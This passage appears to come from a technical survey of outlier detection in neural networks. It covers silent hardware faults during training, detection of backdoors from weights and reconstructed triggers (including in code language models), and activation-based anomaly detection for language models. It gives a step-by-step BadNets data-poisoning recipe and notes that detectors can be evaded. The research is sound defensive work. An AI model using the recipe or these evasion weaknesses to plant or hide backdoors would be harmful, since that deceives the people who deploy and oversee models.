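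The tests of Ranger used six image classifiers and two networks that predict a car's steering angle, with ten inputs per network that it handled correctly. Each of the thousands of trials flipped one random bit in the output of one operation, with numbers stored in a 32-bit fixed-point format. Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed a classifier's answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. Failures fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in one steering network but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other, which computes its angle in a way that magnifies small errors. The tests left out faults in the last layer, where range restriction did not help.

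Ranger added 0.53% to the number of arithmetic operations on average. The measured running time rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, or about 2.4%.

Healthy values rarely crossed the bounds. In the classifier VGG16, they did so for five of 50,000 new images. About 3.5 such cases would be expected if all the images came from one distribution, since the bounds came from 186,056 images and covered 13 layers. Clipping these values did not lower accuracy in any of the eight networks. Setting out-of-range values to zero was much worse and spoiled three of five test inputs in VGG16.

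Tighter bounds catch more faults but make the network less accurate when there is no fault. In a retrained version of the second steering network, lowering the bounds from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile cut the share of faults that caused errors above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. But without faults, the root-mean-square steering error rose from 6.07 to 8.57.

The paper compares Ranger with several alternatives:

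| Method | Failures prevented or detected | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of every computation | 100% | 200% |
| Copies of selected computations | About 60% | 30% |
| Alarm on unusually large values | 99.5% | 74.48% |
| Checksums on some layers | 29.98% | Under 8% |
| Ranger, in classifiers | 97.05% | 0.53% |

The figures come from different experiments, so they give only a rough ranking. The alarm on large values had a false positive rate above 30%, and each alarm required the network to run again. Ranger's false alarms add little computation because it only clips the value and continues.

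These results are for image networks. A language model would need bounds wide enough for its legitimate massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, where activations peak at 2,622, a single bound for a whole layer could miss a faulty value of 1,000 in a coordinate that normally stays near 0.2, but separate bounds for each coordinate would catch it.

### Training on faulty machines

Injected faults may differ from real ones. Ma and colleagues therefore obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and order of operations. All the healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty one. The comparison had three levels:

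- To study single computations, they corrected the faulty machine's results after every attention and feed-forward block.
- To study single training steps, they let its errors build up within a step and then copied over the healthy machine's weights.
- To study whole runs, they made no corrections.

In the first test, three of the 15 machines made no errors. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the attention outputs were wrong on average, while on several others fewer than one in 100 million were wrong. Some errors were far larger than the correct value, with an average ratio of 1,120 in one case. An error that large can still leave the output in range, since it would change a correct value of 0.0001 to only about 0.11.

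The second test used a model the size of Llama3-8B. At the worst step on the worst machine, the norm of the difference between the faulty and correct gradients was 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm, so the fault changed the gradient norm by at most 5.1%. If the norm averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier ZClip example, this shifts its z-score by about 0.2, far too little to trigger an alarm.

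The loss did not reveal the faults either. In the third test, it stayed nearly identical on all machines over 2,500 steps, although the weights drifted apart. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most faulty machines, even though the machines' error rates differed greatly. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small error is enough to put training on a different path, and that later errors have little effect on that path.

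Hardware faults can change the course of training without making the model worse. When the same group fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in another order. But some runs had loss spikes. On one machine, a spike near the end of training left the model with an accuracy of zero on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension task. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also uses real faulty hardware, finds that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

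### Gradient norms and attention logits

The faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected were easier to see. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but some faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the prediction, caused no spikes in the gradient norm, but those in one forward computation raised the largest attention logit to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰.

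Altenbernd and colleagues regard a sudden jump in the logits as strong evidence of corruption because healthy logits change smoothly between steps. Large logits alone are weaker evidence, since those of Moonshot's test model exceeded 1,000 during ordinary training. Altenbernd and colleagues also injected faults far more often than they occur in practice, so their spikes show what a fault can do, but the machines in Ma and colleagues' study are a better guide to what is typical.

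Clipping would shorten a corrupted gradient without correcting its direction. Altenbernd and colleagues instead flag suspicious weight updates and recompute the latest step, which reduced the harm in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. This works if the fault is intermittent and does not recur during recomputation. If the software is deterministic, recomputation also helps identify the cause, because a spike caused by an unusual batch of data will recur.

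Engineers can also limit compute-intensive checks to the most vulnerable computations. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that forward-pass faults did lasting damage mainly when they affected the attention queries and keys. Their system recomputes the queries and keys, monitors how much the residual stream grows, and rescales gradients to make them less vulnerable. It kept training close to normal in two models with about one billion parameters or fewer, and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

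### Checksums

A checksum tests whether a result is consistent with its inputs, however ordinary its size. For a matrix product C = AB, the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. Suppose the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of C are then (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums of 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives

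1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a fault turns 22 into 23, the first row of C adds up to 42 and the check fails. A range check would miss this fault because 23 is also within the range.

Checksums need a tolerance because computers round their results. The standard tolerance assumes that the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. With 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16. Ma and colleagues found that bfloat16 checksums raised false alarms on healthy machines. Float32 checksums flagged errors frequently on only one of the 15 faulty machines. The missed errors may have been smaller than the tolerance or occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The extra checks may also have made faults less frequent by reducing the load on the chips.

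*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how AEGIS, a detection system used at ByteDance, makes checksums more sensitive. Many chips multiply numbers in bfloat16 but add the products in float32. AEGIS computes its checksum from the float32 sums, before the chip rounds them to bfloat16. In one test, the researchers injected errors as large as the median float32 checksum difference in healthy training. Float32 checksums detected 98% of these errors, while bfloat16 checksums detected none. Bfloat16 checksums matched that performance only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large.

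AEGIS doubles its tolerance after a suspicious difference and gradually halves it during quiet periods. A checksum therefore doesn't require assumptions about the distribution of weights or activations, but it does depend on the distribution of rounding errors. A false alarm does little harm, because AEGIS recomputes the suspicious result and reports a fault only if the bits differ.

### Recomputation

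If the software is deterministic, a recomputed result can be compared with the original without any tolerance, because two correct results must agree in every bit. Recomputation usually adds a lot of work, but training software often computes some activations twice anyway, to avoid storing them between the forward and backward passes. AEGIS saves a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the fingerprint of the second.

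This comparison caught a memory fault that flipped one bit of a stored number without triggering the chip's error correction. The published bit strings are one digit short, but the number at most doubled whether the missing digit belongs at the start or the end, so a range check would probably have missed the fault. In another incident, a faulty chip sometimes returned a value near zero when the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. A simple range check could have accepted the faulty value and flagged the correct one.

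Repeating a computation on the same chip can miss a fault if the chip makes the same error twice. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, the processors used for training, also at ByteDance. Some gave a wrong result every time they repeated the computation that had exposed them, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. The group's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, therefore compares different machines. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of their intermediate results. A mismatch narrows the search to a small group of machines, which engineers can remove so training can continue. The system has dealt with 40 incidents.

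### Results from large training runs

AEGIS monitored training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and kept its overhead to 0.86%, partly by computing checksums for only a sample of operations. It detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, finding 12 of the incidents through fingerprints and six through checksums and related warnings. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss, so an alarm for impossible values would have missed most of them.

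Other checks, including repeated training jobs and reviews of crashes, found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. Lei and colleagues also ran ten training jobs on each of eight machines known to be faulty. AEGIS detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests detected two. The comparison probably favours AEGIS, since its alerts had identified nearly all the known faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues likewise report that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective devices.

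Testing new hardware once is not enough. In Zheng and colleagues' data, only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Loss spikes are also hard to trace to hardware. Engineers restarted one run repeatedly from the same checkpoint, and six of ten attempts had spikes, at varying steps. This led them to suspect a defective GPU rather than a software bug.

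The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine with faulty arithmetic that produced gradient norms of about one million, which any outlier test would flag. The developers' hash checks also exposed a software error that had left one worker with some optimizer settings in 64-bit format while the others used 32-bit. A range check would not have flagged those settings.

### Bounds at different stages of training

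Ranger takes its bounds from a network that has finished training. During training, the weights change and a recorded maximum can go out of date. Ling-mini's largest activation grew by about a third during training, so a bound set early would have clipped healthy values later. Doubling the bound would have avoided this and still caught a flip of the highest exponent bit, which makes a typical weight or activation about 10³⁸ times as large. A fixed bound can therefore work throughout training if it only needs to catch enormous errors.

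Gradients are harder to bound. Altenbernd and colleagues criticise an earlier method that returned to a saved state whenever a gradient left a fixed range, because healthy gradients can also reach extreme values and the method could not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

AEGIS avoids outdated reference values by comparing machines at the same training step. Large runs train many copies of a model on different examples and combine their gradients. For each operation, AEGIS takes the 90th percentile of the checksum differences across copies and issues a warning if one copy's difference is far above it, for example a million times as large. This needs more than ten copies, because with ten or fewer the usual interpolated 90th percentile is at least a tenth of the largest difference. No difference can then be more than ten times the percentile, so the warning can never appear.

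The system issued 21 such warnings, about one per 1.7 million GPU-hours. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from a single GPU that looked highly suspicious but passed every offline test. Three came from three different GPUs while the model was warming up, when values can be unusual without any fault. Lei and colleagues do not explain the last one. Comparing machines at the same step therefore did not completely remove the effect of training stage, even with a threshold about a million times the reference value.

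## Finding backdoors from outlier weights

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary tests don't reveal it, because the model handles inputs without the trigger correctly. Recomputation, which exposes faulty chips, doesn't help either, because the hardware is working correctly. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of the altered training in the finished weights.

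### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The best-known method, BadNets, poisons the training data of an image classifier. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), used it to make test cases for their detector:

1. Choose a target class and a trigger, such as a white square covering about 1% of the image.
2. Add the trigger to a random selection of training images and change their labels to the target class. Between 10% and 20% of the images were poisoned ones.
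3. Train the network as usual.

The network learns both its normal task and to assign images containing the square to the target class. A classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign assigned 97.4% of test images with the trigger to the target class. Its accuracy on normal images was 96.5%, against 96.8% for a clean model, a difference few users would notice.

### A row that stands out in the final layer

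The final layer of a classifier has one row of weights, W(i), for each class. It multiplies this row by the features z from the layer before and adds up the products to get the score for class i. In plain SGD, one training image changes the row as follows:

new W(i) = old W(i) + η × (y(i) − p(i)) × z

Here y(i) is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, and p(i) is the probability the network assigns to class i. The row therefore moves towards the features of images with label i and away from the features of all other images.

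*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) explains why poisoning changes this pattern. The poisoned images come from every class and keep most of their original features, but all carry the target label. The target row therefore moves towards features from every class. In most image networks these features come from a ReLU function and are never negative, so the row's average weight should rise. The factors y(i) − p(i) sum to zero across classes, so these updates must also lower the other rows by the same total amount.

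To find such a row, Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and apply Dixon's Q test for a single outlier:

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

If nine classes have averages between −0.010 and −0.002 and the tenth has 0.010, Q is 0.012/0.020, or 0.6. For eight classes, the published critical value is 0.468 at 90% confidence. Q doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, and it can come close to 1 even with few classes, whereas the z-score has a low maximum in small sets. But two target classes with similar averages would mask each other, because Q depends on the gap between the top two averages.

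The main experiment used 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. In one group of backdoored models, the trigger was a small coloured polygon.

| Threshold for Q | Clean models flagged | Polygon backdoors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.297 | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.38 | 3.8% | 2% |
| 0.433 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.492 | 1.0% | 8.0% |

In the other group, the trigger was an Instagram filter over the whole image, and the test did worse. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 9%, but its detailed results give a miss rate of 16.3% at the same false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 4%, the miss rate was 19.7%. The paper's headline result, 98% detection with under 4% false positives, therefore seems to hold only for the polygon triggers.

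Even at that level, most alarms could be false in practice. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a threshold of 0.38 would flag about ten backdoored models and 38 clean ones in every 1,000. The measured error rates may also be too low, because Fields and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same models on which they measured those rates. In TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) add that natural variation in final-layer weights differs between architectures and data sets. They suggest setting the threshold from a large collection of clean and backdoored networks.

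The separation was perfect in a more uniform comparison of 20 clean and 40 backdoored traffic sign classifiers. Poisoning adds images to the target class, so a large class might produce the same signature without a backdoor. However, the target row stood out whether the target class had 210 original training images or 2,250. Among the TrojAI models, Q tended to be higher when attackers poisoned more of the data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers.

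The test missed the backdoor in one age classifier. The target row had risen, as the theory predicts, but it had started unusually low and was still not the largest. A comparison with other classes can't detect such a change. Fields and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows about the test can hide this signature, though this lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Pruning sensitive channels

The second test looks for the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels, each responding to a particular pattern. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reason in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* that a channel that detects a small trigger must react strongly to a small change in the image. A channel's Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of the change in the channel's output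 to the change in the input.

Computing this constant exactly is hard, but the weights give an upper bound. If s(k) is the spectral norm of the weights for channel k, and S(1), S(2) and so on are the spectral norms of the earlier layers, then in a network with ReLU activations

Lipschitz constant of channel k ≤ s(k) × S(1) × S(2) × …

All channels in a layer share the factors for the earlier layers, so comparing them requires only s(k). For convolutional layers, Zheng and colleagues compute an approximation to it. Their method sets a channel's weights to zero if

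s(k) > layer mean + u × layer standard deviation

They first checked the idea on a network with a known BadNets trigger by measuring how much the trigger changed each channel's output. Most channels with extreme changes also had unusually high bounds. They then pruned ResNet-18 models with backdoors from several attacks, using u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger image data set. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's target.

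| Data set and attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets with one target | 100% | 1.38% | 93.86% | 93.46% |
| CIFAR-10, different trigger for each image | 97.91% | 9.88% | 93.87% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-10, average of seven attacks | 98.72% | 2.81% | 94.03% | 93.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, average of seven attacks | 97.47% | 1.89% | 63.43% | 62.39% |

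Pruning took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor and needed no images. For most attacks, lowering u removed the backdoor well before it reduced normal accuracy, so a range of values worked.

The range of suitable values for the cut-off u depends on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 in general, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, a value that did not work for the other networks. A cut-off of 9 can never prune a channel in VGG-16's first two layers, because each has only 64 channels and no z-score among 64 values can exceed about 7.9. Choosing u also requires measuring how well the attack still works after pruning, which someone who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

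The method repairs a model by pruning outlier channels, without testing whether the model has a backdoor. If the spectral norms in a clean layer of 512 channels were normally distributed, an average of 0.7 channels would exceed the threshold of u = 3, so a pruned channel is poor evidence of an attack. Pruning one or two channels usually reduces an image network's accuracy only slightly, but the same approach would be riskier in a language model, where removing one extreme weight can ruin the model.

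### Neural Cleanse and its anomaly index

Wang and colleagues' detector, Neural Cleanse, applies an outlier test to reconstructed triggers instead of weights. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, so it should take a much smaller change to move an image into that class than into any other.

First, it treats each class as a possible target and searches for a trigger that sends clean images from all other classes there. The trigger consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

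altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × Δ

The search minimizes the classification error for the assumed target plus a penalty on the size of the trigger, which is the sum of the mask values. It adjusts the penalty so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

Second, the detector compares the sizes for all classes using

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Since 1.4826 is 1/0.6745, this is the absolute value of the modified z-score.

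Third, it flags any class whose index exceeds 2 and whose trigger is smaller than the median. Unusually large triggers don't count.

A robust score matters because many classifiers have few classes, and a three-sigma rule can never flag a single outlier among ten values. Suppose the ten triggers for a digit classifier have sizes 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The smallest has an ordinary z-score of −2.6 but an anomaly index of 5.5. If a second backdoor reduces the 90 to 14, the two small triggers mask each other and have z-scores of only −1.9 and −1.8, but their anomaly indices are still 5.0 and 4.8.

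Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that classify digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions were below 2. In four models, the detector flagged only the true target class. In the other two, both face models, it also flagged wrong classes: one in the model with 2,622 classes and 23 in the model with 1,283.

The paper interprets an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the value is an outlier, but it means that a normally distributed value would lie that far from the centre only about 5% of the time. Only small triggers are flagged, which halves the rate for each class. If trigger sizes were normally distributed, a model with ten clean classes would still have about a 20% chance of at least one false flag, and a model with 1,283 would have 29 on average. Wang and colleagues' clean face model with 1,283 classes had none,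 so trigger sizes are probably not normally distributed. They tested only five different clean models, too few to measure the false positive rate.

The detector can also miss backdoors because it compares each class's reconstructed trigger with those of the other classes. In the traffic sign classifier, when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors, small triggers were too common to stand out. The reconstructed triggers for infected classes were still smaller than those for clean ones, so a person could have seen two groups in the sizes. The detector can also miss large triggers, since those above 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image had reconstructed sizes similar to those for clean classes.

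Neural Cleanse needs clean images and much more computation than the weight tests, but it produces a trigger that an investigator can test. It took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 classes before Wang and colleagues introduced a shortcut. Retraining the models on images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels reduced attack success to at most 6.7%.

### Weight signatures in language models

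The final-layer signature has not carried over to language models of code. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined models that judge whether a program is vulnerable or whether two programs do the same thing. The triggers were renamed variables or inserted lines that have no effect on the program. Hussain and colleagues plotted the final-layer weights for the two answers in 27 backdoored models, built from nine pretrained ones including CodeBERT and CodeT5. None showed the shift that Fields and colleagues had found. In the models that compared two programs, the backdoors worked at least 97% of the time.

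Hussain and colleagues suggest that a larger model spreads the backdoor over more weights, and that subtle triggers require smaller changes. Their second experiment counts against the first explanation. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier layer, so the backdoor could not spread to the rest of the model. Four such models had attack success above 60% but showed no clear shift.

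The original test was also poorly suited to these models. With two classes, the second-largest average is also the smallest, so Q is always 1, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The theory also requires non-negative features, and Hussain and colleagues do not discuss whether their models have them. The study therefore shows that a visible shift is not a general sign of a backdoor, but it leaves open whether a comparison with many clean models would find a subtler shift.

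In a narrower comparison, Hussain and colleagues also found no significant differences between the attention weights and biases of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models, according to the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024).

### Classifiers trained on other models

To find the signature, several TrojAI teams collected many clean and backdoored models, described each by its weights, and trained a classifier to separate the two groups. Reese and colleagues describe two main versions of this method.

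One summarizes every layer by statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, kurtosis and largest singular values. A standard method such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns which combinations indicate a backdoor. The other version uses individual weights. It selects up to 25 weight tensors and 1,000 weights that separate the training models well, and computes

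probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a · x + b)))

where x contains the selected weights and the training sets a and b.

The programme measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| TrojAI round | AUC, layer statistics | AUC, individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
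| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The question-answering results show that backdoors can leave a detectable pattern in the weights of text models. However, these models were much smaller than current large language models, and the detectors could learn from other models in the same round. For a fixed data set and trigger, the layer-statistics method became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades significantly on large ones. Reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach as models grew, but they consider it computationally infeasible for today's largest language models because there are too many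 possible text triggers.

Selecting individual weights also risks picking ones that separate clean from backdoored models only by chance. With 60 models of each kind, a weight unrelated to backdoors has an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Among 100 million independent weights like this, the highest AUC would be roughly 0.8. Checking whether a signature is real requires models that were not used in the selection, which is why TrojAI kept its test models secret.

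### What a clean comparison set requires

A classifier can only learn what clean models look like from its training examples. If all the clean models were trained with one learning rate and all the backdoored models with another, the classifier could score perfectly by recognizing the learning rate. The two groups therefore need the same mixture of architectures, tasks, data and training settings, and the model under test should come from a similar mixture.

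Weight positions also don't correspond between separately trained networks. In tests on image classifiers trained from random starting weights, the individual-weight method reached an AUC of only 0.54 on handwritten digits and 0.44 on traffic signs. Sorting the weights within each tensor before comparing them raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting made detection worse when the models shared a pretrained starting point, because it discarded positions that already matched. For one such group of ResNet models, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80. Subtracting a clean reference model's weights often helps with such models, and is related to detection from fine-tuning differences.

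The number of training models needed varies. In a controlled experiment with small networks that classify images of clothing, 20 were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and the method also worked on a trigger not used in those 20. TrojAI supplied between 120 and 288 training models in most of the rounds that tested individual weights. Training even 20 large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the programme fine-tuned existing ones for its language model rounds.

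Reese and colleagues warn that unusual but harmless weights can cause false alarms, and that pruning and quantization can mimic or obscure the signs of a backdoor. The extreme weights in language models without backdoors could also set off a detector based on maxima or kurtosis.

A high AUC means that backdoored models tend to score higher than clean ones within a test set, but it doesn't determine what threshold to use. If all the scores shifted on a new kind of model, the AUC would stay the same but the old threshold would be useless. TrojAI's first measure, cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes. In one malware-detection round, the layer-statistics method had an AUC of 0.72, well above chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

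One TrojAI team proposes screening models quickly with weight analysis first, then reconstructing triggers for the flagged models. A working trigger would be stronger evidence than a probability score, but it would not prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that clean models also develop "natural trojans", exploitable shortcuts such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

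## Flagging unusual inputs from a language model's activations

A tester can look for backdoor attacks by checking each input as the model processes it, instead of searching the weights. The tester records activations on trusted inputs, for which the model is behaving as intended, then flags any new input whose activations differ too much from the recorded ones. If the new input contains a backdoor's trigger, its activations may reveal the attack. According to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center, detecting an attack this way should be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing its trigger. The tester still has to reduce thousands of activations to one score.

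### Averages and counts over neurons

A simple option is to compute a z-score for each neuron and average over a layer. Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, do this for image classifiers. For each class, they record every neuron's mean and standard deviation over the training images that the network classifies correctly. A new image then gets a score for each class:

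score = average over neurons of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

A low score means the image fits the class. As printed, the formula lets positive and negative deviations cancel, so a layer would score zero if half its neurons deviated by +5 and half by −5. The paper's sample scores are all positive, which suggests the software used absolute values. The formula also fails for neurons that never fire for a class, because their standard deviation is zero. One neuron in the paper's digit classifier has practically no activation for six of the ten digits.

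In one network, choosing the class with the lowest average z-score correctly classified 99.15% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.56% for the network's own output. To reject images that were not digits, Meegahapola and colleagues used a different score, which compares the layer's overall pattern of activations with the average pattern for each class. It rejected 97.69% of clothing images and 98.32% of images that combined two digits, but also 15.36% of ordinary digits. Rejecting images when the network's confidence was below 95% removed 0.68% of ordinary digits but only 41.74% of the combined ones.

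Averaging can hide a large deviation in a few neurons. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, one that is 20 standard deviations from its mean adds less than 0.005 to the average.

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, count unusual neurons instead. They take each neuron's normal range from clean data, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and compute

score = number of neurons outside their normal range

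With these percentiles, 2% of a neuron's normal values fall outside its range, so an ordinary input has on average 40 out-of-range neurons among 2,000. To measure false positives, the paper flags inputs with at least 200 out-of-range neurons. At most a fifth of ordinary inputs can reach that count, however strongly the neurons are correlated, because otherwise the average would be above 40. Ranges based on the minimum and maximum gave the fewest false positives but the weakest detection.

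The tests covered tables, images and sounds. On 12 tabular data sets, RangeAD's average AUC for telling anomalous inputs from normal ones was at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other methods. RangeAD took about 2 milliseconds to score a test set, and the fastest alternative took 3.7. RangeAD is fast because the network has already computed the activations. In an image transformer, it separated everyday photographs from space images and optical illusions with an AUC of up to 0.97, while the best alternative reached 0.68.

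The count also worked surprisingly well on untrained networks, where its average AUC on the tabular data was higher than almost all the other methods'. It must therefore partly measure how unusual the input is, regardless of what the network has learned. Hinkamp and colleagues suggest language models only as future work.

### Mahalanobis distance

Averages and counts treat neurons separately, so they miss unusual combinations, which the Mahalanobis distance can reveal:

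d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the vector of activations, μ is the mean over trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds each neuron's variance and the covariance of every pair. For two neurons with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ = 0.95, so the two neurons nearly always rise and fall together. An input with z-scores of 1.5 and 1.5 has a distance of 1.5. An input with z-scores of 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 9.5, although each neuron alone looks normal. The average absolute z-score is 1.5 for both inputs, and a range count would probably be zero for both. If the trusted activations were normally distributed, only one ordinary input in 100 would have a distance above 3.0.

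For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, Σ contains 8.4 million different numbers, and estimating them takes a lot of data. With 4,096 or fewer trusted inputs, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be used. With 8,192, the trusted inputs have an average d² of about 4,100, while new inputs from the same normal distribution average about 8,200. A threshold based on the trusted inputs would therefore flag nearly every new input. Even with 100,000 trusted inputs, new ones would average about 4,270, nearly two standard deviations too high.

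The tester should therefore set the threshold on separate trusted inputs. The tester needs fewer inputs if they keep only the directions in which activations vary most, or ignore correlations, but either shortcut can discard the unusual combination of activations that the distance is meant to detect. Extreme values among the trusted inputs can also inflate the covariance estimate Σ and mask later anomalies.

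### Combining layers

An anomaly may appear in only some layers, so testers often combine scores from several. Adding the raw scores can hide the anomaly. Suppose normal inputs average 60 in one layer, with a standard deviation of 2, and 500 in another, with a standard deviation of 50. An input that scores 70 and 500 is five standard deviations above average in the first layer, but its total of 570 is only 0.2 standard deviations above the average total.

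*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) replaces each layer's score with a p-value, roughly the share of normal inputs that score at least as high. For normal inputs, p-values are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 in every layer, whatever the distribution of the original scores. The method then combines the p-values across layers and sets the final threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, such as 1%, on normal inputs. That rate holds only if later normal inputs come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

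### Good answers for unusual reasons

ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for cases in which a model's output looks normal. In its main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber tampers with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. A method that detected this difference could warn the owner.

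ARC distinguishes detecting abnormal processing from detecting unusual inputs, because a model can process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input normally. ARC hoped to find a mathematical explanation of the model's normal behaviour and test whether it still applied to each new input, but had no adequate definition of "explanation" at the time. Outlier tests rely on the simpler assumption that unusual processing produces statistically unusual activations.

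### Quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this assumption at the research group EleutherAI. They used models that they had trained to answer in two different ways:

1. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that mention a character. If the character is Alice, the model should answer correctly. If it is Bob, the model should follow a faulty rule, which sometimes gives the right answer anyway.
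2. They recorded activations on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's role. These were the trusted inputs.
3. They scored questions from the hardest quarter in both roles and computed the AUC for telling Bob's from Alice's.

In an earlier version, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each role, with no overlap between the trusted and test inputs. In a comparison using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection was then as hard or harder on every task except modular addition.

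Some of the many detectors tested used activations directly, and others used attribution, an estimate of how much each attention head affects the choice between "yes" and "no". Activations and attributions were each scored with Mahalanobis distance and with the local outlier factor, which checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours. The table gives the AUC for the local outlier factor after combining layers.

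| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.853 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |
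| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.619 | 0.642 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Detectors using attribution were nearly perfect on sentence implication in Mistral, where those using activations did no better than chance, but they did worse than activation-based detectors on sentiment. In Llama, both types failed on city populations, although the model had learned the quirk.

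The published averages somewhat understate how well outlier detection works on Llama. The local outlier factor on activations scores an average of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, but Llama's average includes three tasks on which the model had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently. Without those tasks, Llama's average is 0.843. However, five of the remaining seven tasks are arithmetic, and the scores on the other two are near chance.

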